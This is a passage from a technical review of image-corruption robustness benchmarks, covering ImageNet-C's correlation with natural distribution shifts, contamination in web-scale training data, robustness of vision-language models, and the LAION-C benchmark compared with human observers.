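| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.70 |

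Spreading six corruptions over six categories instead of two raises the average correlation from 0.67 to 0.72, and adding more corruptions per category raises it further. An uneven spread across categories lowers it. Laugros and colleagues started with benchmarks that had two corruptions from each category and replaced some so that certain categories had more than others. The average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 in the most uneven group.

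These results support covering many kinds of change, but the improvement over existing benchmarks is modest and doesn't extend to every test set. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P predict performance on ImageNetV2 better than the new benchmarks do, and Laugros and colleagues can't explain why. The results also come from only 21 networks, and with a sample that small, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. Comparing benchmarks on the same networks removes some of this uncertainty, but differences of a few hundredths could easily change with another selection of networks.

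### How 0.24 and 0.9 can both be right

For ImageNetV2, the correlation is 0.24 in one study and around 0.9 in the other. The results differ mainly because Laugros and colleagues correlate raw accuracy losses, while the earlier study first removes the part that clean accuracy explains.

The three invented networks in this table lie exactly on the trend for ordinary networks, on both corrupted and natural images.

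| Invented network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Loss on corrupted | Loss on natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 35 | 57 | 35 | 13 |
| B | 76 | 42 | 64 | 34 | 12 |
| C | 84 | 58 | 74 | 26 | 10 |

The losses have a correlation of 0.97. But effective robustness is zero for every network on both tests, so the corruption score adds no information beyond clean accuracy.

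Laugros and colleagues recognise that raw losses are comparable only between networks with similar clean accuracy, and they say that theirs meet this condition. But their networks include an ordinary ResNet-18 and a large ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images, and in the 204-network study, networks of these types have clean accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2%.

Both losses are also calculated by subtracting from the same clean accuracy, which can itself make them correlate. If clean, corrupted and natural accuracy varied independently with equal variance, the two losses would still have a correlation of 0.5. Real accuracies aren't independent, so this example can't be used to correct a measured correlation, but it shows that a positive correlation between losses is weak evidence that corruption scores predict performance on natural images.

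The corruption score added very little information about how networks with the same clean accuracy would perform on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. It can be used to pick good networks from a group of very different quality, but so can clean accuracy, which takes less computation to measure. Both studies used networks from 2021 or earlier, so the correlations may not hold for current models.

### When accuracy follows a line

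In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely clean accuracy predicts accuracy under a shift. They trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which resembles the logit scale but is based on the normal distribution. On this scale, 50% accuracy becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

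For many shifts, plotting the models' accuracy on the shifted test set against their accuracy on the original one gave a nearly straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and at least 0.99 for four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy under some corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a linear fit between the two had an R² of 0.99 for fog and at least 0.94 for brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transform, spatter and saturate. For Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, so two models with equal clean accuracy can differ greatly on noisy images. Many corruptions fit a line better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but Miller and colleagues leave the reasons open.

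They offer a simple theory of when a line appears. Suppose there are two classes, each a round cloud of points, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends on the distance from the centre of each cloud to the boundary, divided by the spread of the cloud. If a shift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

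where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a clean accuracy of 90% becomes about 82%, and 98% becomes about 92%. The shift may also move the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, such a move hardly matters, because a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary.

Gaussian noise breaks the linear trend between clean and corrupted accuracy because real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Take two classifiers that each use one feature. The class centre is 10 from the boundary with a standard deviation of 5 in the first, and 1 from the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the second. Both have a clean accuracy of 97.7%. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the first to 97.5% and the second to about 81%. If the noise instead doubles the variance of each feature, both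 fall to 92%.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The result also fits the frequency account of noise, since photographs vary little in fine detail.

For ordinary models, accuracy on fog or brightness corruptions provides mostly the same information as clean accuracy. Accuracy on Gaussian noise provides more, but there is no reason to expect the additional information to apply beyond noise and similar corruptions.

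Natural shifts don't always follow the line either. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse under the shift.

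### Does similarity decide what carries over?

Mintun and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two papers from 2020. Robustness to a simulated change should carry over to a real one if a network represents the two changes similarly, but probably won't otherwise. They didn't test this on real images, but the other studies' results allow a rough check.

Most of the evidence suggests that corruption scores predict performance on natural images when those images have similar damage. Robustness to simulated blur predicts robustness to real blur. Video frames often have motion blur and compression damage, and effective robustness on them correlates with robustness to simulated blur and pixelation, but not to simulated fog. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on frames from YouTube videos by 6.3 percentage points. Training on corrupted images produced almost no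 improvement on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs without any particular damage.

The tissue images are perhaps the best example, because the researchers knew that hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the colours. Miller and colleagues trained models on images with random colour changes designed to imitate this. Accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably, and R² for the linear fit between accuracy at the old and new hospitals rose from 0.40 to 0.77. Pretraining on ImageNet, which doesn't imitate the colour shift, didn't strengthen this relationship.

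Other results fit less well. Among the ResNet-50s trained on corruptions, the one trained on greyscale images had the highest effective robustness on the YouTube frames, which are in colour. In the clothing experiment, repainting training images in the style of artworks helped slightly more with heavily occluded clothes than erasing random rectangles did, even though erasing imitates occlusion. Both differences are small enough that they could have other causes, such as better overall accuracy.

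A proper test would measure similarity instead of judging it by eye, but Mintun and colleagues' measure doesn't work on most natural test sets. It compares a network's features for an altered image with its features for the original, but a blurry photograph from Flickr has no sharp original. ImageNet-ES has originals because its photographs show ImageNet pictures on a screen. Researchers could use it to measure how close each simulated corruption is to a real change in camera settings, and check whether the closest corruptions best predict performance.

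## Models trained on web-scale data

Many current vision systems build on networks pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and the best of these networks have far lower error on ImageNet-C.

### Current ImageNet-C scores

*DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's network of that name, compares nine large pretrained networks. Each network's pretrained weights stay frozen, and a single linear layer, trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set, maps its features to one of the 1,000 labels. The input images are 448 or 512 pixels wide, depending on the network. Accuracies are in percent.

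| Network | Learned from | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 7B | Images alone | 88.4 | 19.6 | 91.1 |
| PEcore G | Images with text | 89.3 | 22.7 | 92.2 |
| DINOv2 g | Images alone | 87.3 | 24.1 | 81.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 g | Other networks | 88.0 | 27.1 | 83.8 |
| AIMv2 3B | Images with text | 87.9 | 29.5 | 82.3 |
| SigLIP 2 g | Images with text | 89.1 | 30.0 | 92.2 |
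| Web-DINO 7B | Images alone | 85.9 | 31.2 | 75.6 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | Images with text | 87.9 | 33.0 | 85.2 |
| Franca g | Images alone | 84.8 | 40.0 | 67.6 |

AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is about 79%, so DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average error of roughly 15%. DINOv3's error on clean images is 11.6%, which means corruption lowers its accuracy by about 4 points on average, compared with 37 for ResNet-50. Later models therefore have little room to improve on this test.

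ImageNet-C scores still separate networks with similar clean accuracy. Seven of the nine have a clean accuracy between 87.3% and 89.3%, but their mCEs range from 19.6 to 33.0. The scores also rank networks differently from results on artworks. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 11 points on ImageNet-R but makes more mistakes on ImageNet-C.

These figures aren't comparable with scores at the standard 224 pixels. To test a 512-pixel network, a tester has to either enlarge the official ImageNet-C images or corrupt larger originals, which the same blur degrades less.

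### Architecture, size and training data

The effect of model size is easiest to isolate in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), which lists three sizes of DINOv2 trained to imitate the same larger network on the same 142 million images. The paper compares them with Proteus, three networks of the same designs trained to imitate DINOv2 networks using only ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. All six have a linear layer trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C scores are presumably mCEs at 224 pixels, since the DINOv2 paper reports almost the same score for its smallest model at that resolution.

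| Design | Parameters (approx.) | DINOv2 clean accuracy (%) | DINOv2 on ImageNet-C | Proteus clean accuracy (%) | Proteus on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 81.2 | 54.3 | 81.8 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 83.4 | 42.8 | 84.9 | 38.6 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 86.3 | 31.4 | 86.2 | 29.9 |

The largest of the three DINOv2 models has a clean accuracy 5 points higher than the smallest and an ImageNet-C mCE 23 points lower. Size therefore matters a great deal within this family, but it predicts mCE poorly across families. EVA-CLIP, the largest network in the first table, has the second-worst mCE there. Web-DINO and DINOv3 have about 7 billion parameters each, and their mCEs differ by nearly 12 points.

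The two ViT-L networks in the Proteus columns had the same teacher, and the one not trained on the 142 million images does slightly better on ImageNet-C. A network can evidently become robust without being trained on web images itself. But this network's teacher was trained on them, so the robustness may still have come from web data.

*DINOv3* comes closest to a controlled comparison of architectures, though it reports results on natural test sets instead of ImageNet-C. It distils a 7-billion-parameter network into a transformer with 86 million parameters and a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with 89 million. At 512 pixels, the ConvNeXt is 1.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and the transformer is 2.8 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Training matters more than architecture, at least on the artworks in ImageNet-R. At 256 pixels, a ConvNeXt of the same size trained on labelled images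 from the full ImageNet, which has about 22,000 categories, scores 57.3% on ImageNet-R, while the distilled one scores 77.2%. On ObjectNet the gain is under 3 points.

The limited evidence on ImageNet-C itself also suggests that a network can do well without attention, the operation that defines transformers. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026), a convolutional network with 57 million parameters scores 42.5, and CAFormer-B36, which uses attention and has 99 million, scores 42.6. The two models also differ in other ways. Architecture may matter more for individual corruptions than for the average. Erol (2026) reports in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* that Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models on ten kinds of corruption and found that the image encoder's design strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

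More web data doesn't guarantee a better score either. *DINOv2* (2023) tests frozen networks with a linear layer at 224 pixels. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, OpenCLIP's ViT-G, trained on 2 billion captioned web images, scores 45.3, while iBOT, a smaller network trained on the full ImageNet, scores 43.9. On ImageNet-R, however, OpenCLIP leads by 87.8% to 51.0%.

The training task is a likely reason. CLIP-style training matches pictures to their captions. iBOT and the DINO networks are instead trained to give consistent outputs for different views of one picture, an objective similar to AugMix's consistency term, and this training usually blurs and recolours some of the views. The best networks on ImageNet-C may therefore owe part of their lead to augmentation rather than to web-scale data.

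### Familiar damage in web images

LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, surely includes many blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs, so a network trained on it has already been exposed to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. A high score on the benchmark could then reflect that exposure rather than an ability to handle new kinds of corruption.

The best evidence on this problem, which researchers call contamination, comes from drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed test-like images from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and retrained CLIP:

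1. They added the ImageNet training set to LAION, then measured the similarity of two images by comparing the features that an existing CLIP model gives them.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP from scratch on the rest.

After this pruning, the test images were no more similar to CLIP's training images than to ImageNet's. CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. By the usual trend, an ImageNet-trained network with the same clean accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training set explain little of CLIP's success.

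A year later, a team with several of the same members came to a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The first study had deleted sketches that resembled test sketches but left most others in place. The new study found that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The team used thousands of hand-labelled examples to train classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only the 57 million images it could confidently call natural.

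The table compares CLIP trained on this set, LAION-Natural, with CLIP trained on other sets of the same size. Accuracies are percentages averaged over test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

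Accuracy on renditions falls by more than half when the training set contains none, and recovers when renditions are swapped back in. The swap is the most convincing evidence, because the random sample differs from LAION-Natural in other ways, including its many images that are neither clearly photographs nor clearly renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so it probably isn't limited to small ones.

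Exposure to the style therefore made the difference, even without close copies of the test pictures. By analogy, training on noisy photographs of any subject might prepare a network to classify noisy photographs of frogs. But neither study's main results concern corruption. The 2024 team labelled a photograph as natural if it kept its fine texture, even with a minor filter applied, so LAION-Natural probably still contains many grainy and compressed pictures.

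The OpenCLIP result is a reason for caution about the analogy. OpenCLIP, which was trained on web data, led iBOT by 37 points on renditions but had no lead on ImageNet-C. Exposure to the ordinary blur and noise in web images may therefore help less than exposure to drawings, though the comparison is inconclusive because the two networks also differ in size and training task.

A direct test would remove damaged photographs from a web collection, retrain, and measure the change on ImageNet-C. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of shift but foresee trouble where the shift is hard to define. Corruption seems to be such a case, because most web photographs are already JPEG-compressed and a good portrait often has a blurred background. Researchers could still remove the worst 10% or 20% by some measure of quality. LAION-C takes a different approach, using distortions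 chosen because they are rare on the web.

### When familiarity is good enough

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness does not depend on what the network saw in training, so robustness gained from training on blurred images still counts. Someone whose cameras produce blurred photographs has little reason to object that a network has seen blur before.

If a model has seen similar corruptions in its web training data, a good score on the benchmark's 15 corruptions is weaker evidence that it will handle a new one. A delivery company that expects rain and camera shake can still take a good score on similar damage more or less at face value. The score is less reliable for a company installing a new type of sensor, which may fail in a way that no web photograph shows. Even when the web contains the same general type of corruption, such as blur, it has to resemble what the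 user will encounter, and phone snapshots may be poor preparation for images from a defective microscope.

The 2024 study suggests a remedy that needs little extra data when they differ. The more natural photographs a training set already contained, the fewer renditions it needed for a model to reach a given accuracy on renditions. If the same holds for corruption, adding a modest number of examples from the faulty microscope could improve accuracy on its images considerably.

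### Questions about damaged pictures

Many people now use these networks inside vision-language models, where an image encoder passes its features to a language model that answers questions. VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, tests such models with 42 graded corruptions and seven changes that are either on or off, such as flips and greyscale, for 133 settings in all. The main results cover nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, tested on multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly covers perception, and MMMU-Pro, which covers university-style reasoning.

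The models trained on web-scale data tolerate noise and compression fairly well, although noise is among the hardest corruptions for ResNet-50. They do worst when a corruption disturbs the image's layout or sampling. On MMBench, the largest losses come from elastic distortion and from upsampling, which resizes the image and leaves interpolation artefacts. Each model loses between 26 and 34 points on its worst corruption there.

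Some changes that leave every detail visible also do a lot of harm. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Saxena and colleagues suspect the image encoder, which cuts the picture into square patches and may misread them when their contents shift. They don't compare it with an encoder that works differently, so this remains a hypothesis. A simpler explanation for the flips and colour changes is that they can change the right answer while the answer key stays the same, whereas a corruption should leave the label unchanged. A horizontal flip changes the answer if the question asks which object is on the left, and inverting the colours can change it if the question asks about colour.

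### Answers a model can guess without looking

A model can answer some questions from the text alone, and damage to the image won't affect those. VLM-RobustBench therefore also runs every model without the image. Visual gain (VG) is the accuracy with the clean image minus the accuracy without any image, and the Relative Corruption Error (RCE) is the share of that gain that a corruption destroys:

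$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{no\ image}}}\times 100\%$$

Suppose a model scores 90% with clean images, 78% with corrupted ones and 42% with none. Corruption removes 12 of the 48 points that clean images add, so the model's RCE is 25%. An RCE above 100% means that a model scores lower with corrupted images than with no images.

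The average visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so raw losses on MMMU-Pro make the models look more robust than they are. Upsampling at its highest strength has an RCE of 66% on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro. Averaged over all 133 settings, Gemma-3-12B has an RCE of 24% on MMMU-Pro but loses less than 3 points of accuracy.

Dividing by a small visual gain also magnifies random variation. Qwen3-VL-4B has an average RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, meaning its accuracy was higher on corrupted images. Its visual gain there is 7.1 points, so the difference is only about half a point of accuracy on a sample of 532 questions.

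Size affects robustness less in these vision-language models than it did in DINOv2. On MMBench, the average RCE is 3.9%, 5.2% and 3.5% for Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. InternVL3.5 improves a little with size, from 7.7% to 6.0%, but its largest model is still less robust than the smallest Qwen3-VL model.

Accuracy alone can miss some of the effects of corruption. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how a model distributes probability over the answer options. Under corruption, a model can still choose the right answer but assign it less probability, and overall accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on questions it originally answered correctly.

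### Commercial and compressed models

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, pictures and sound, including six of Google's Gemini models. They used 273 questions, and annotators discarded altered pictures and recordings that people could no longer interpret, about a fifth of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.2% correctly on clean input. Heavy visual noise lowered its accuracy by 10.6 points and heavy defocus blur by 0.5, while low resolution raised it by 0.9.

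Noise lowered the accuracy of the six Gemini models by 8.9 to 15.6 points, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least. With so few questions, a single accuracy near 84% is uncertain by about 2 points, so the models' order is weak evidence of which is more robust. The discarded pictures may also explain the small gains, because clean accuracy covers all 273 questions, while accuracy under corruption covers only those with a usable altered picture, which may be easier.

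The loss from noise looks worse than in VLM-RobustBench, but the two benchmarks set their noise levels differently. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports standard deviations, which are easier to compare with ImageNet-C. If it uses the same scale as ImageNet-C, a standard deviation of 0.10 falls between severities 1 and 2, and 0.25 is close to severity 4. The paper tests the large model GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro, where the model scores 62.9% with images and 41.9% without. Gaussian noise up to 0.10 makes no clear difference. Noise of 0.25 lowers the score by 5.6 points on a subset of 180 questions (95% interval 0.6 to 10.6), which is roughly a quarter of the 21-point gain from images on the full set.

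*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that corrupting images at severity 5 lowers the accuracy of an open LLaVA model with a CLIP encoder from 61.9% to 57.4% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The paper's new training method reduces this drop from 4.5 to 3.1 points. A classifier choosing among 1,000 labels would normally lose far more, because its answers are harder to guess than many of those in GQA.

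Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, apply blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation to chemistry and mathematics questions. Their index averages four quantities: the relative loss of accuracy, the change in calibration error, the loss of variety in the answers, and the severity of new mistakes. For models that don't report confidence, they average the other three. This can help or hurt a model's score, although they say it does neither. If calibration barely changes and each of the other terms is 0.2, the index is 0.15 with calibration and 0.20 without. They report a clean accuracy of zero for Claude Opus 4.7 on one multiple-choice set, which is worse than guessing and more likely reflects a fault in reading the model's answers than poor visual ability.

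Compressing a model for phones and robots, by using a smaller network or lower numerical precision, may make it more fragile. Erol compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with weights stored in 4 bits, and SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters at ordinary 16-bit precision. On 100 images that both models had answered correctly, a blur close to severity 2 lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points.

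Erol also ran Qwen2.5-VL at 16-bit precision to separate the effect of compression from other causes, and reports that storing the weights in 4 bits adds 3 percentage points of sensitivity to blur. That is a difference of three answers on 100 images, which is too small to show whether compression matters.

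## LAION-C and the comparison with human observers

People can recognise objects in images distorted in ways they have never seen before, so researchers have long used human performance as a standard for corruption robustness. Networks were far behind people on distorted images in 2017, but by 2021 the best ones outperformed them on many distortions. LAION-C, published in 2025, repeats the comparison with distortions meant to be rare even in web-scale data.

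### How the gap narrowed from 2017 to 2021

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people recruited online to tell ten breeds of dog apart. They first looked through 25 clean photographs of each breed, which they could consult again during the test. Each test image appeared first under its strongest blur or Gaussian noise, and returned at a weaker level only if the participant had got it wrong, so nobody saw a clean version of a test image before a distorted one. Three networks, including ResNet-50, went through the same procedure.

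People and networks did about equally well on clean images, where people averaged 92.9%. On distorted images people did much better, even after the researchers had trained the networks further on blur or noise. The strongest noise was about twice as strong as ImageNet-C's severity 5, because people in early trials still did well at around severity 5. This suggests that severity 5 Gaussian noise leaves enough information to identify an object, at least with ten labels to choose from.

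The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, partly because the networks had only 250 photographs for the extra training. The scoring may also favour people, because a correct answer at one level counted as correct at every weaker level. Someone who guesses afresh each time has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, and would then be marked correct at the mildest level. The networks without extra training would benefit much less, because they gave nearly every heavily distorted image the same label.

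In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in a laboratory, with 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers used the short exposure and the noise to match the way networks process an image in a single pass.

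People and the three networks did about equally well on greyscale images and altered colours. People had a small lead on low contrast and a larger one on uniform noise, blur and rotation. The networks also became biased towards certain categories as the images got worse. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong noise a bottle, while people kept using all 16 categories about equally.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 90 people, 52 models and 17 test sets. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.9% accuracy. A large Vision Transformer trained on 14 million images reached 73.3%, slightly more than people, and Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, reached 82.9%. The best models were ahead of people on 12 of the 17 test sets,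 including uniform noise and low contrast. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

More training data explained most of the progress. In a regression over the 52 models, a large training set clearly raised accuracy, while a transformer design alone did not. Data augmentation also mattered. SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, did unusually well on noise and low contrast, but so did networks trained with labels and the same augmentations.

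Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the short viewing time limits human performance. But they left out conditions in which people averaged below 20%, so the scores don't cover images too damaged for people but still recognizable to a machine.

### Six artificial distortions

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions, each with five intensity levels, to test models whose web-scale training data already contain the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. These distortions should be rare on the web.

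| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes of the local average colour | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
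| Stickers | Pastes on 16-by-16-pixel pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid | by 50 of 255 brightness steps | by 150 to 255 steps |

(The paper describes the mosaic setting both as a tile size and as the number of tiles per side. Only a tile size makes sense, since larger tiles destroy more detail.)

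The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. The researchers grouped its narrow categories into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. They removed pictures that showed objects from more than one class and kept 273 per class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 test images.

LAION-C sets its corruption levels so that accuracy falls from near-perfect to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. The top level had to reduce either people or a medium-sized Vision Transformer to guessing. Larger models can still do well at that level. A huge Vision Transformer trained on LAION images gets 57% on the strongest checkerboard corruption and 47% on the strongest glitch corruption.

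The researchers estimate that stickers hide 66% of the object at level 1 and 92% at level 5. These figures don't match the sticker counts very well. The 100 stickers at level 1 can cover at most 51% of a 224-pixel picture, while the 1,200 at level 5 would cover nearly all of it if placed at random.

### Are the distortions really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues support their claim with a search, a comparison of difficulty and a measure of distance between image collections. They searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms and easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is unfamiliar. They describe no matching search for their own distortions, and two of these have obvious counterparts online. Photo mosaics are a common kind of poster, and the glitch effect is modelled on a public program for making glitch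 art.

The LAION-C paper argues that a test on which models score almost perfectly may be familiar to them, so a harder test is probably less familiar. On the same 16 classes, models levelled off at high accuracy on ImageNet-C, while their LAION-C scores were lower and varied much more.

A distortion's difficulty doesn't show that it is unfamiliar, because a familiar kind of damage can be hard if it destroys information. Photographs taken in near darkness are common on the web, and training can't recover what the sensor failed to record. An unfamiliar distortion can also be easy. A CLIP network scores 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, which would count as familiar if high accuracy implied familiarity. The researchers also made the images harder until people or a network could only guess, so the resulting difficulty can't serve as independent evidence of unfamiliarity.

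Their last measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a network computes for two collections of images:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average feature vector of a collection, Σ is the covariance matrix of its features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With features from a CLIP network, the distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

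The comparison supports the claim, but it describes whole collections, so it can't show whether particular images are present. If 1% of LAION-400M were mosaics, a network would have been trained on 4 million of them, yet LAION's average features would hardly change. Both distances must also partly reflect subject matter, because even undistorted ImageNet photographs differ from typical web images. Measuring the same distance for the undistorted photographs would show how much.

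LAION-C's distortions are probably rarer on the web than ImageNet-C's, but they are unlikely to be absent. A more direct test would be to remove similar pictures from the training data and retrain, as other researchers did with drawings.

### Fine-tuning on the distortions

Low scores could mean that the distortions leave nothing to recognise. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the huge Vision Transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

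| Distortion | Before, all levels | After, all levels | After, level 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

Most of the benchmark is clearly solvable. The experiment is also better evidence of unfamiliarity than the raw difficulty, because it separates missing information from missing practice. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The information was there all along, and the network hadn't learned to use it. On the strongest stickers, even the fine-tuned network is not far above chance, so most errors there probably come from information that is gone. (The sticker figures are less reliable than the others, since the five published levels average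 61.0% after fine-tuning instead of 67.4%.)

The fine-tuned scores are better read as a minimum for what is possible. The CLIP network that scores 98.6% on the checkerboard already exceeds one of them, and more careful fine-tuning might raise the scores. Li and colleagues instead treat them as an upper bound that no normal model should be expected to reach.

### Differences between models

The researchers tested 58 vision models. In their main results, average accuracy on LAION-C ranges from 19.2% for DenseNet-201, trained only on ImageNet, to 67.5% for EVA-G, a very large transformer. The models rank similarly, but not identically, on ImageNet-C. Among the 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two benchmarks is 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models rank in the same order on both if there are no ties.

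Li and colleagues also report that nine models pretrained on LAION have a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks. They take this as a sign that LAION-C separates models better. However, the four LAION-pretrained models in their results table average 36.4%, 42.3%, 54.8% and 57.3% overall, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. The 27% figure probably includes differences between levels, and making the hardest level harder can increase these differences on any benchmark.

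### People against models on LAION-C

Nineteen students completed a total of 11,400 trials in the laboratory experiment. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, over ten times as long as in the 2018 and 2021 experiments, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice images had different distortions so that participants could not learn the test distortions in advance.

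The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five levels. The third column of numbers shows the highest score on each distortion among the 16 vision models with detailed results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
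| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models match or outperform the best people, which is right for most of the benchmark. The best models are far ahead on three distortions and about level on vertical lines and glitched images. The exceptions are mosaics, where the best person is ahead by 4 points, and the strongest vertical lines, where people beat every model.

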